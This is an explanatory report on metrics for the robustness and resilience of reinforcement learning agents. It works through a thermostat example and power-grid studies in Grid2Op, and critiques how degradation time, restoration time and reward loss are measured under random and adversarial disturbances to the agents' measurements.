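# Measuring the robustness and resilience of reinforcement learning agents

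## What robustness and resilience mean for a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. Researchers have trained agents to control robots, traffic lights and power grids, where sensors fail, conditions change and attackers may tamper with the data. Robustness is how well an agent maintains its decisions and performance while something disturbs it. Resilience is how fully and how quickly it regains its performance after a drop. Researchers have used both words in several senses, so it helps to define them first with a small example.

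### A thermostat as an agent

A thermostat that heats a single room is an example of an agent. Every five minutes it receives an observation, the temperature reading from a sensor on the wall, and chooses an action, how hard to run the heater. The room warms or cools, and the agent earns a reward, such as 10 points minus one for every degree between the room's true temperature and 20 °C. One pass through this loop is a step, and a complete sequence of steps is a run (many papers write "episode").

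An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Training adjusts the policy, which then usually stays fixed. In this report, a "trained agent" is one with a fixed policy unless stated otherwise.

The rewards of a run add up to its return. Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, gives the quantity that training tries to maximize as

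$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s_t is the state of the environment at step t, a_t is the action, r is the reward, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The thermostat calculations below use γ = 1, so every step counts the same.

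The state includes the room's real temperature, while the observation is the number the sensor delivers, which may be wrong. A good deal of testing involves differences between the two.

### What a tester can disturb

A tester can disturb an agent's observations, its actions or its surroundings. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) apply this division to teams of agents in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A wall sensor that reads four degrees too high disturbs the observation. This fault doesn't change the room directly, so it can do harm only through the heater settings that follow from it. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, disturb only observations, altering the measurements that reach a power-grid agent and leaving the simulated grid alone. A sticking relay that ignores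 one command in ten disturbs the action, and an open window disturbs the surroundings. Each kind of disturbance may be random or chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible.

To measure how much a disturbance reduced an agent's performance, the tester compares the disturbed run with a reference run, in which the same agent faces the same scenario without the disturbance.

A simulated reference run records what the agent would have earned without the disturbance, including the effects of bad weather. Studies of infrastructure often compare performance with its level just before the disruption instead. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, describes the most common loss measure as the area between the observed curve and the pre-disruption level. For the thermostat, this measure is inaccurate on any evening when the weather turns very cold, because the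 room would have cooled a little anyway and the measure attributes that cooling to the sensor fault. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) defines the reference as the case in which no disruptive event occurs, but it also assumes that the undisturbed system holds its nominal level throughout, which a simulated reference run does not require.

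This only works if the weather is the same in both runs. A simulator generates its weather from a stream of pseudo-random numbers, and the seed is the number that starts the stream. Two runs with the same seed get the same cold front at the same minute. If the seeds differ, the gap between the runs is due partly to the fault and partly to luck. Taft (2017), in *Electric Grid Resilience and Reliability for Grid Architecture*, makes the same criticism of power companies' outage statistics. Storms vary from year to year, so comparing two years' figures mixes the grid's qualities with the events that happened to hit it. A simulator can easily replay the same year, which is impossible on a real grid.

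Two runs with the same seed can still get different random numbers if the simulator draws them only in certain situations, since the two rooms differ after the first changed heater setting. A separate random stream for the weather prevents that. A policy that chooses partly at random needs a seed too. One pair of runs still covers only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a study of how researchers measure resilience, points out that conclusions from a single curve are specific to the event behind it, which is a reason to repeat the comparison over many scenarios.

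### One curve that falls and rises again

Suppose that in the reference run the room stays at exactly 20 °C, so the agent earns 10 points at every step. In the disturbed run, the sensor reads four degrees too high for four steps. The thermostat receives a reading of 24 °C and shuts off the heater. The room loses a degree per step, and the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6. Then the sensor recovers, the heater comes on, and the room gains half a degree per step until it is back at 20 °C eight steps later. The reward, plotted against time, falls and then climbs back to the reference line.

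| Part of the curve | How to read it off | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Gap to the reference run at the lowest point | 4 points |
| Degradation time | Onset of the disturbance to the lowest point | 4 steps |
| Restoration time | Lowest point to the recovered level | 8 steps |
| Loss during | Return lost while the disturbance lasts | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points |
| Loss after | Return lost once the disturbance has ended | 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 14 points |

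Over these twelve steps, the reference run earns 120 points and the disturbed run earns 96. The total loss of 24 points is the area between the two curves. Dividing 96 by 120 gives 0.8, the ratio of actual to expected area that *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* lists as a measure of overall resilience. Either number is useful for ranking agents, but a shallow loss that lasts hours can produce the same total as a deep one that lasts minutes. The total also doesn't show that more than half of the thermostat's loss comes after the sensor is working again.

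The drop and the loss during a disturbance measure robustness, while the restoration time and the loss afterwards measure resilience. The separation is imperfect because the restoration time also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. If the tester makes the sensor fault last twenty steps instead of four, the thermostat holds the room at 16 °C for the sixteen extra steps, because the faulty sensor reads 20 °C at that temperature. The loss during the fault rises from 10 to 74 points, and the restoration time, counted from when the room first reaches 16 °C, rises from 8 steps to 24. The loss afterwards is still 14 points, and the agent itself has not changed. A restoration time is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of the disturbance is reported with it.

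This agent recovers without learning anything from the episode, and its policy is the same at the end as at the start. It gets the room back to 20 °C because it receives a true reading again and reacts to it.

An agent can have one property without the other, and Li and colleagues describe both cases. A policy that is resilient but not robust copes with many awkward starting positions, yet fails as long as noise or an outside force keeps acting on it. The thermostat above is roughly of this kind, since it fails completely with a bad sensor but recovers once the sensor is good. A policy that is robust but not resilient works reliably under constant disturbance but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because it met few such states in training. A heater on a fixed timetable is similar, because sensor faults don't affect it but it provides no extra heat if the room starts at 10 °C.

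The performance an agent loses after a disturbance can be a misleading measure of its resilience. An agent whose performance hardly drops has little to regain, so it will look resilient whether or not it could have recovered from a large drop. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the agent in a state that a disturbance has already produced and then leaving it undisturbed.

### Where the words and the curve come from

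The ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience in a way that is almost opposite to current engineering usage. Stability was a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returned faster and fluctuated less was more stable. Resilience was persistence, the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships between populations. His example was the spruce budworm, an insect in the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada that had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature balsam fir, so the forest is highly unstable by Holling's definition. He still credited it with enormous resilience, because the outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch and so allow the community as a whole to persist.

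More than two decades later, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave the competing ideas separate names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance together with the speed of return to a steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime. Holling thought people could raise engineering resilience while ruining ecological resilience. For example, steady, moderate cattle grazing makes a semiarid grassland more productive for a while, but it favours grasses that cannot survive drought, and woody shrubs replace them when a dry spell comes.

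The performance curve measures engineering resilience, which assumes that there is one normal level to return to. If the sensor fault is bad enough for the pipes to freeze and burst, performance never returns to normal, so the run has no restoration time. Resilience in Holling's ecological sense is about how large a fault it would take to burst the pipes, which can't be determined from a curve recorded under a milder fault.

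The resilience triangle comes from disaster engineering. Tierney and Bruneau (2007), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Resilience*, measure resilience by how well infrastructure functions after a disaster and how long it takes to return to its previous performance. On a graph, performance drops vertically when an earthquake strikes and slopes back up as repairs proceed, and the area between the drop and the slope represents the total loss. Performance can also degrade gradually, as when a room with a faulty thermostat cools, so degradation time needs its own entry. Many authors call the graph a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) sensibly argues for "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance.

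Taft excludes recovery from resilience. He defines a power grid's resilience as its ability to withstand stress, or to degrade gracefully, without a sustained outage. He classes what happens after such an outage begins as reliability, and argues that the speed of repair depends on the utility company as much as on the grid. Much of what he calls resilience is called robustness in this report. His objection applies less to an agent in a simulator, because no repair crew is involved and the agent recovers through its own actions, at least once the tester has removed the disturbance.

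### The field as Pullum found it

Pullum, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set out to collect every published way of measuring the stability, robustness or resilience of reinforcement learning. Her search of three databases, completed in October 2020, returned 16,015 results. Removing extraneous material left 699, removing duplicates left 580, and dropping volumes of conference proceedings left 546. She then excluded papers that were not about reinforcement learning, did not address any of the three properties, or contained neither a metric nor any theory. Of the 248 that remained, 169 were on robustness, 76 on stability and 3 on resilience.

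The three resilience papers dealt with flight-simulator training, the placement of software functions in a network, and attacks on smart cities. Pullum classifies their metrics under the number of hostile actions needed to cause an error, variation in performance, and accuracy. None of these categories measures recovery time. Pullum also doesn't mention recovery when describing how authors used the word "resilience". She says they used it as a synonym for robustness or, most often, to mean robustness to different or additional data.

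The count of three depends on the search terms. The search could have missed a paper that measured recovery but called it "adaptation", so the count is better evidence that the term was rare than that the measurement was. The confusion over terms, though, is well documented. Pullum found that papers rarely agreed on definitions and that several used stability and robustness interchangeably. She also found 35 papers that gave quantitative measures without specifying what the agent was supposed to be stable or robust against. Five years after her search closed, Li and colleagues still complained that research on teams of agents conflated robustness with resilience.

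Readers who move between these papers are most likely to misread the word "stability." Pullum defines it as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning that a small change in the training data should lead to a similar model. To test this with a thermostat, one could train it ten times on slightly different winters and check whether the policies agree. Her collection is broader than her definition, since 50 of the papers rely on Lyapunov theory, which is used to prove that a system stays near an equilibrium or returns to it. Holling meant something close to this by "stability" in 1973.

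Tjhay and colleagues use "stability" in a different sense, to mean that a trained agent gives the same output when its input is disturbed. A stability metric measures how much the agent's chosen actions change, whereas a reward-impact metric measures how much return the agent loses. If ten training runs produced ten nearly identical thermostats, and the same half-degree sensor error made all of them switch off the heater, learning would be stable in Pullum's sense, but each agent's decisions would be unstable in Tjhay and colleagues' sense.

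## A power-grid agent with disturbed measurements: changed actions and lost reward

An agent that runs a power grid on bad measurements can cause a blackout. Its main job is to manage congestion, which means keeping the current on every line below the thermal limit, above which the line overheats. Tjhay and colleagues chose this job for their tests. They also had a legal reason, since the European Union's AI Act requires robustness and resilience in high-risk sectors but gives no detailed method for assessing either.

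### The grid and the agent

The tests ran in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission company RTE. At each five-minute step, the agent receives measurements such as power flows, generator output and consumer demand, and it chooses an action. The run ends if there is a blackout. A line's loading is its current divided by its thermal limit, so a loading of 1 means the line is at its limit. Overloads are dangerous because a line that stays above 1 for three steps in a row disconnects, and losing one line can trigger a cascade of failures elsewhere (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023, *Managing power grids through topology actions*).

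Tjhay and colleagues used a small grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads for its standard grid of this size, and recommends it to new users. The agent operated the grid in 35 scenarios of up to 8,064 steps (28 days) each.

The agent was a pre-trained "curriculum" agent, named for the stages of its training. Lehna and colleagues describe these stages for a larger grid with 66,918 possible topology actions. A topology action changes how the elements at a substation are connected, which reroutes power. First, a program called the teacher tries every action whenever the grid comes under stress and records which one helps most. The researchers keep the few hundred actions recorded most often. A rule-based tutor then chooses from this shorter list by simulating each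 action, and a neural network called the junior learns to imitate the tutor. The final agent, the senior, starts from the junior's weights and improves through reinforcement learning.

The finished agent is idle most of the time. When no line is loaded above 0.9, it only reconnects lines that have dropped out. When a line exceeds 0.9, the neural network ranks the available actions, and the agent works down the ranking until it finds a suitable one.

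This threshold limits how a disturbance can change the agent's behaviour on a quiet day. If the busiest line is at 0.86 but a false measurement puts it at 0.92, the agent rearranges a substation unnecessarily. If the line is at 0.95 but the measurement is 0.88, the agent stays idle while the line approaches its limit. An error that moves a reading from 0.40 to 0.50 usually changes nothing, because the agent is idle at either value.

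### Three sources of disturbance

Tjhay and colleagues built three programs that alter the agent's measurements. The random program imitates natural faults, such as a failing sensor. The gradient-based program estimates which inputs most influence the agent's choice and disturbs the measurements accordingly. The learned program was trained to find damaging disturbances.

The random source represents chance faults, while the gradient-based and learned sources represent an adversary. An agent could easily cope with random faults but do badly against an adversary, because random faults mostly occur when a mistake would do little harm, while a trained source can learn to target moments when a line is close to its limit.

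Grid2Op lets an agent simulate an action before carrying it out, and the curriculum method relies heavily on this. If a tester disturbs the measurements but lets the simulation run on true data, the agent can still check its actions against accurate data, which a real control room with faulty sensors might not have. The test would then overstate the agent's robustness.

### The measures

The study uses six measures of robustness, some for the agent's decisions and some for their consequences. It also measures recovery, using the timing and size of the drop in reward. In the formulas for robustness, T is the number of steps in the disturbed run and r_t is the reward at step t. The label "ref" marks values from the reference run. The agent chose action a_t, and would have chosen â_t without the disturbance. N is the number of steps at which the two differ. For an input i, such as the measured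 output of one generator, m_i is the number of times the source disturbed it and n_i is the number of those disturbances that changed the action.

| Measure | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in total reward | $\sum_{t=1}^{T_{ref}} r_t^{ref} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ | Reward impact |
| Survival time | $T$ | Reward impact |
| Reward per action | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ | Reward impact |
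| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | $1000 \, N / T$ | Stability |
| Similarity of the changed actions | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a_t \neq \hat{a}_t} \mathrm{sim}(a_t, \hat{a}_t)$ | Stability |
| Share of disturbances to input i that change the action | $n_i / m_i$ | Stability |

The last measure is the most useful for an engineer with a limited budget, because it shows where a better or duplicate sensor would help. For example, if a source disturbs one generator's reading and one consumer's reading 200 times each, and the action changes 30 times for the generator (a share of 15%) and twice for the consumer (1%), the generator's sensor is the one to improve or duplicate first.

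When a source disturbs several inputs at the same step, a changed action counts against all of them, including those that had no influence. The share also doesn't reflect how much harm a change does, so an input that often causes harmless changes looks worse than one that occasionally causes a blackout.

### A similarity score by hand

The similarity measure is the least intuitive of the six, and its value depends heavily on the method used to compare two actions. A busbar is a conductor that joins elements together, and a substation with two busbars can act as two separate nodes. Suppose that, with true measurements, the agent would move lines A and B and a generator to a substation's second busbar. With disturbed measurements, it moves the same two lines but a consumer instead of the generator.

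A standard way to compare two sets is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items they share by the number of items in either:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, \hat{a}) = \frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|a \cup \hat{a}|} = \frac{|\{A, B\}|}{|\{A, B, \text{generator}, \text{consumer}\}|} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

If the disturbed agent had acted at a different substation, the two actions would have had nothing in common and the score would be 0. It would also be 0 if the agent had done nothing.

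Another reasonable method is to compare the whole grid, element by element. The 14-bus grid has 57 connections that an agent can assign to a busbar: two ends for each of 20 lines, plus 6 generators and 11 loads. The two actions above treat 55 of the 57 alike, so the score is 0.96. Two actions that each move three elements at different substations still agree on 51 of 57, or 0.89. Almost any two actions score high because each leaves most elements where they were, so a similarity score can't be interpreted without knowing its formula.

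Neither method measures whether the substitute action was any worse, and two very different actions can solve the same problem. Lehna and colleagues compared their best rule-based agent with a reinforcement learning agent that had the same list of actions, and found that the two relied on different substations to route power around the same bottleneck. Their average scores of 48.90 and 49.12 were not statistically significantly different, on a scale where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 80 means completing every scenario.

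### What the disturbances did

With random faults at the 100% setting, Tjhay and colleagues' agent changed 33.7 actions per 1,000 steps and lost a modest amount of reward and survival time. When the disturbances came from the learned source, it changed 53.4 actions per 1,000 steps and kept less than 30% of its reward and survival time.

The rate of changed actions was about 58% higher with the learned source than with the random source, but the damage was disproportionately greater. A run that lasts the full 8,064 steps at the random source's rate contains about 272 changed actions, while a run that ends after 30% of that time at the learned source's rate contains about 129. The learned source did far more harm with roughly half as many changed actions, so an operator who had only the count would badly underestimate the harm.

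The learned source's disturbances were the most damaging, yet the substitute actions they caused were closer to the original actions than those caused by random faults. The similarity score was 0.025 for the learned source and 0.004 for random faults.

However, I would not build much on a gap between 0.025 and 0.004.

On a scale like the Jaccard index, where identical actions score 1, both averages mean that the substitute actions had almost nothing in common with the originals. An average of 0.025 could arise if one changed action in 20 overlapped with the original by half and the others didn't overlap at all. For an average of 0.004, it would be one in 125. The safer conclusion is that similarity didn't predict damage in this test.

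### How an early blackout distorts the total reward

An agent earns nothing after a blackout, so its total reward falls automatically when a run ends early. If the disturbed run is the shorter one, the difference in total reward splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{ref} - r_t\right) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{T_{ref}} r_t^{ref}$$

The left sum is the reward the agent lost by running the grid worse than usual, and the right sum is the reward it had no chance to earn.

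Suppose an undisturbed agent earns one point per step for 8,064 steps. Under disturbance, agent A earns 0.8 points per step and survives to the end, losing about 1,613 points. Agent B earns the full point at every step until a blackout at step 2,419, losing 5,645 points. Agent A has the higher total reward, even though agent B has the higher reward per action (1.0 against 0.8). Most grid operators would prefer agent A, and they would need both measures, plus the survival time, to understand why.

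In the study's most striking result, the agent kept less than 30% of its reward and less than 30% of its survival time under the learned source. If the two shares are about equal, the agent earned nearly its normal reward at each step until the blackout, and almost all of the lost reward comes from the sum on the right. The falls in reward and survival would then not be separate findings.

Reward per action corrects for the length of the run, but it favors runs that end before a difficult period, because their averages include only the easier steps. A fairer method is to compare the disturbed and reference runs only over the steps that both survived, and to report the blackout separately.

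Very different outcomes can also have the same average survival time. The average is about 29% if 10 of 35 runs last to the end and the other 25 fail almost immediately, but also if every run fails after eight days. An operator might be able to prepare for a failure that takes eight days to develop, but not for one that happens at once. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports the number of completed episodes as well as the steps survived, which separates the two cases. It also counts the steps with an overload, which can reveal a grid that is under strain but hasn't failed yet.

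### Two ways to count a changed action

The number of changed actions depends on what the tester compares each action with. One method is to query the policy twice at each step of the disturbed run, once with the true measurements and once with the disturbed ones. If the two actions differ, the disturbance changed the action. The other method is to compare the actions in the disturbed run, step by step, with those in a separate reference run.

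These two counts can differ widely. Suppose a single false reading at step 100 makes the agent rearrange a substation, and every later measurement is correct. Querying the policy twice gives a count of one. But the grid is now configured differently than in the reference run, so the agent may face different overloads and respond with different actions for days. Comparing the two runs might give a count of 50, although 49 of those actions were correct for the situation the agent was in.

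The same-state count better measures how easily a disturbance changes the policy's actions. Comparing with a separate run also captures the after-effects of earlier mistakes, which are real but belong with the consequences. If the learned source's 53.4 came from that comparison, part of it would reflect a grid that was already in trouble.

Even the same-state count depends on the state of the grid. The curriculum agent only chooses between topology actions when a line's loading is above 0.9, so a disturbance that pushes the grid into that range more often gives the agent more decisions to make and more chances to get one wrong. Reporting changed actions both per 1,000 steps and as a share of the steps on which the agent was active would help to distinguish a policy that is easy to mislead from a grid under constant stress.

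### Newer tests of grid controllers

The study came out of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's page in the EU's research database, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists no other publication with robustness or resilience in its title. The project planned three open competitions for 2026, including one on Grid2Op, according to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*.

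An entry to the power-grid competition shows how hard it is to give two controllers the same disturbance. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has no learned policy and instead simulates possible actions ten minutes ahead and picks the best. The grid has 118 buses and 186 lines, and each scenario lasts a week. This time an opponent program disturbs the controller's surroundings by disconnecting lines, while the controller's measurements stay correct.

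The opponent follows a peculiar rule. It can attack 22 lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues took advantage of this by deliberately keeping one such line disconnected in each region. They then ran the controller on 764 scenarios with and without this trick, using the same seeds:

| Controller | Attacks that took place | Scenarios completed |
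|---|---|---|
| Opens the selected lines | 62 | 706 (92%) |
| Does not open them | 2,378 | 679 (89%) |

The seeds fixed the attack schedule, but the controller's own actions determined which attacks went ahead. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. The lower row is arguably better evidence of robustness, since the controller completed 89% of the scenarios while facing about three attacks in each. The trick improved the results by avoiding attacks, and it might backfire against an opponent without the rule, because a grid with missing lines has less spare capacity.

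A similar problem affects any source that reacts to the agent, including a learned one. Two agents tested with the same learned source may receive different disturbances because they lead the grid into different states. A tester should therefore record the number and size of the disturbances each agent received.

In the competition, the controller completed more scenarios in the final test than in the validation phase (189 of 208, compared with 184 of 208), but its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The score includes operating costs and renewable energy use, and the two phases used different scenarios, but Krame Kadurha and colleagues had not found the cause of the drop.

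Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, ran a test closer to the one by Tjhay and colleagues. Their agent manages a local grid in northern Germany by reducing solar generation or the demand from heat pumps and car chargers. It observes only 10% of the buses. The researchers added random noise to its measurements, in proportion to the manufacturer's stated error range for the sensors, and applied its actions to the true state of the grid. Each test case is a separate moment with a fixed number of control steps, so no blackout can end a run early and distort the total reward.

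Noise made almost no difference to the outcome. The agent reduced the total size of voltage and line limit violations by 98.9% without noise and by 98.8% with it. But noise did change the decisions of the classifier that determines whether the agent needs to act, increasing its false alarms from 7 to 49 and its missed violations from 4 to 15. A stability metric would therefore have shown a clear effect, while the reward-impact metric showed almost none.

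An inaccurate model of the grid was much more harmful. Hoppe and colleagues trained another agent on a simulated grid in which the electrical properties of each line were wrong by a random amount, typically about 5%, and tested it on the correct grid. The reduction in violations fell to 79.6%, and the number of cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301. However, the two agents had different network sizes and were trained separately, so some of the gap may come from the training and not from the wrong model. The test is closer to measuring stability in Pullum's sense, which is how much the learned policy depends on its training data.

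Hoppe and colleagues tested only random noise, so their result is encouraging for ordinary sensor errors but doesn't extend to an adversary. Tjhay and colleagues' agent also coped fairly well with random faults, yet it lost more than 70% of its reward when the disturbances came from the learned source.

Training against an opponent is one possible defence. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) compares agents trained with and without an opponent, five times each. The agents trained with an opponent earned lower rewards during training and varied less between training runs, which the paper interprets as a sign of more stable and robust policies. But low variation between training runs is again stability in Pullum's sense, and the agents would have to be compared with a reference run to show whether they are robust.

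Any such comparison also needs enough runs. Lehna and colleagues found that scores depended strongly on the seed, so they tested every agent on 24 scenarios with 30 seeds. The reinforcement learning agent's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points between seeds. One of their improvements to the rule-based agent raised its score by only 3.4 points, so a comparison on a single seed could easily have missed it.

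## The same power-grid agent and its recovery

A blackout ends a run, so the power-grid agent can recover only from the drops in performance that it survives. Tjhay and colleagues examined those drops in the same 35 scenarios they used to test robustness, comparing the agent's reward and the state of the grid with those in the reference run. The agent recovered from many drops, but the reported averages don't reliably measure how well it recovered, because the rule for timing a recovery is sensitive to ordinary fluctuations and blackouts probably remove the worst cases.

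### How the study measures a drop

The total loss is again the area between the two reward curves. If t₀ is the step at which the disturbance begins and T is the last step of the comparison, the area is

$$A = \frac{\Delta R_{t_0} + \Delta R_T}{2} + \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T-1} \Delta R_t, \qquad \Delta R_t = r_t^{ref} - r_t$$

This is the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them. For the thermostat, whose reward matches the reference run's at the start and end, it gives the same 24 points as simple addition.

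The times depend on two steps: the one with the lowest reward, and the one with the highest reward after that.

$$t_{min} = \arg\min_{t_0 \le t \le T} r_t, \qquad t_{max} = \arg\max_{t_{min} \le t \le T} r_t$$

Degradation time is t_min − t₀, and restoration time is t_max − t_min. Tjhay and colleagues also report how far the reward falls and how high it climbs afterwards. Since one run can contain several drops, they count the drops per 1,000 steps. They don't specify how large a drop must be to count, or where one drop ends and the next begins.

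The formulas above differ from the published ones in two ways. The paper's formulas measure time in whole episodes, but its results are in steps, since a degradation time of 479 episodes would be impossible in a test of 35 episodes. The paper also subtracts the reference reward from the disturbed reward, which would make losses negative, but its tables list them as positive.

As written, the formulas could also affect the results. They use the extremes of the disturbed agent's own reward without comparing it with the reference run, so a cold evening that lowers the reward in both runs could determine the lowest point. The tables list gaps between the two runs, so Tjhay and colleagues may have used the extremes of the gap instead.

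### A drop that lasted about a day

One of the study's graphs shows the reward during part of a run under the gradient-based source. The reward falls behind the reference run from about step 2,800, reaches its lowest point near step 2,990 and peaks near step 3,100. At five minutes per step, the fall takes about 16 hours (190 steps) and the rise about 9 hours (110 steps).

An earlier drop lasts from roughly step 2,500 to step 2,800. Both drops therefore last about 300 steps, close to the 288 steps in a day. Electricity demand rises and falls daily, so easing demand may explain these recoveries as much as the agent's actions do, although two drops are too few to establish a pattern.

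The disturbance continues during this recovery. The gradient-based source alters every measurement at every step, so the agent returns to a normal reward while its readings are still wrong. In the thermostat example, by contrast, the room warmed up only once the sensor worked again. Tjhay and colleagues report no test in which the disturbance ends partway through a run, so we can't use their data to separate the loss during a disturbance from the loss after it. Their recovery times describe how the agent copes with a continuing disturbance, so they partly measure robustness.

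### The average drop in reward

The reward averages cover the two adversarial sources and five settings of the random source, which differ in how likely it is to disturb the measurements. "Largest loss" is the furthest the disturbed agent fell below the reference run, and "largest gain" is the furthest it rose above that run.

| Source | Degradation time (steps) | Restoration time (steps) | Largest loss | Largest gain | Drops per 1,000 steps | Area per 1,000 steps |
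|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 479 | 527 | 9.50 | 8.53 | 0.64 | 47.44 |
| Random, 40% | 436 | 481 | 10.76 | 7.20 | 0.80 | 145.91 |
| Random, 60% | 453 | 411 | 9.95 | 8.27 | 0.88 | 55.08 |
| Random, 80% | 480 | 393 | 10.93 | 8.19 | 0.84 | 111.44 |
| Random, 100% | 431 | 405 | 10.64 | 8.23 | 0.84 | 77.96 |
| Gradient-based | 476 | 467 | 8.13 | 8.54 | 0.62 | 9.75 |
| Learned | 424 | 518 | 8.75 | 6.47 | 0.38 | 109.34 |

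The learned source did by far the most damage, but an engineer who saw only this table might think it was one of the milder ones. It has the shortest degradation time and the fewest drops. Its largest loss is smaller than the random source's at any setting, and its area is smaller than the random source's at 40% or 80%.

Degradation times lie between 424 and 480 steps in all seven conditions, a spread of 13%, while the outcomes range from nearly normal operation to collapse. Because the measure varies so little between such different outcomes, an operator can't learn much about the agent from it.

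The area changes more, but erratically, going from 47 to 146, then to 55, 111 and 78 as the random source becomes more active. More frequent faults shouldn't make the loss smaller, so chance differences between runs probably explain much of this variation. The tables give no measure of spread, so we can't tell how large those differences were.

According to Tjhay and colleagues, the gradient-based source leads to longer degradation and restoration times than the random source. This holds against three of the five random settings for degradation time and three of the five for restoration time, but the random source at 20% makes both times longer than the gradient-based source does. Their broader conclusion, that the agent copes well with the gradient-based source, has better support, since the area is only 9.75 and the source changed just 1.7 actions per 1,000 steps.

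Multiplying the number of drops by their length gives another reason for doubt. Under the gradient-based source, there are 0.62 drops per 1,000 steps, and they last 943 steps on average. By this calculation, the agent would be falling or recovering about 58% of the time, compared with 36% under the learned source. It would therefore spend more time falling or recovering under the gradient-based source, which barely affects it, than under the learned source, which causes blackouts.

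### Extreme points exist in any two noisy curves

The timing rule may explain much of this. Every curve has a lowest point, and the part after it has a highest point, so the rule produces a degradation time and a restoration time even when nothing went wrong.

If two runs of 1,000 steps differ only by independent random noise at each step, the lowest point is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the degradation time averages 500 steps. The highest point after it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the remaining steps, which average 500, so the restoration time averages 250. Under the rule, this would count as a decline of nearly two days and a recovery of nearly one, although the agent never had a problem. Comparing the runs over 2,000 steps would double both times.

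This calculation shows how similar times could appear under very different sources of disturbance. If the length of the comparison and the daily cycle of demand mostly determine where the extremes fall, the harm done by the disturbance will have little effect on those times. The calculation doesn't predict Tjhay and colleagues' numbers, because actual grid rewards are not independent from step to step and because they somehow divided their runs into separate drops.

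The gains in the table support the same conclusion. Under the gradient-based source, the disturbed agent's reward exceeded the reference run's by 8.54 at its best moment, more than the 8.13 it lost at its worst. Tjhay and colleagues suggest that the agent is trying to recover part of the lost reward, but an agent with a fixed policy generally has no record of what it has lost. A simpler explanation is that one changed action leaves the two runs with different grid configurations, and each configuration does better at different times. The gains and losses then largely cancel out, which would also explain the tiny area.

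Restoration time is measured until performance reaches its highest point, which can be long after performance is back to normal. If the thermostat's room were within a hundredth of a degree of 20 °C from step 12 but only reached exactly 20 °C at step 200, its restoration time would be 196 steps instead of 8, even though nobody in the room would notice the difference in temperature.

### What an early blackout removes from the averages

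When a drop ends in a blackout, there is no recovery to measure. Tjhay and colleagues don't explain how they handled such drops, but leaving them out or cutting them off at the blackout would make a fragile agent look better.

Suppose agents A and B both go through ten drops and recover from each of the first nine in 100 steps. The tenth drop is severe. Agent A causes a blackout, while agent B recovers after 1,100 steps. If the tester averages only the completed recoveries, agent A's restoration time is 100 steps and agent B's is 200, so agent B gets the worse score even though it avoided a blackout.

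The areas suggest that the study's averages have this problem. Under the random source at 40%, the agent kept about 90% of its reward or more, and under the learned source it kept less than 30%. If the area included the reward lost after a blackout, it would be roughly seven times as large for the learned source. It is smaller, at 109 compared with 146, so it must cover little more than the steps before the blackout, when the agent was still earning a fairly normal reward.

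The low number of drops may have a similar cause, since an agent that fails during its first serious drop cannot have a second. A run under the learned source lasted at most about 2,400 steps on average, so a rate of 0.38 per 1,000 steps means about one drop per run, or around 30 across all 35 scenarios. The random source at 60% would produce about 250 drops over full-length runs. The averages for the learned source are therefore based on much less data.

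An earlier Grid2Op study, *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids* (Zhao, Chen and Jin, 2022), kept these cases. It started each run with several power lines already disconnected and measured how long each part of the grid took to recover. If a part didn't recover within the run, the study recorded the full length of the run, 100 steps. This understates the severity of a permanent failure, but the failure still raises the average.

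### Whether the grid itself returns to normal

An agent can earn a normal reward while the grid remains in an unusual configuration, so Tjhay and colleagues also compared the state of the grid in the two runs. They treated each state as a long list of numbers, or vector, and calculated the cosine similarity between the disturbed state s′ and the reference state s at the same step:

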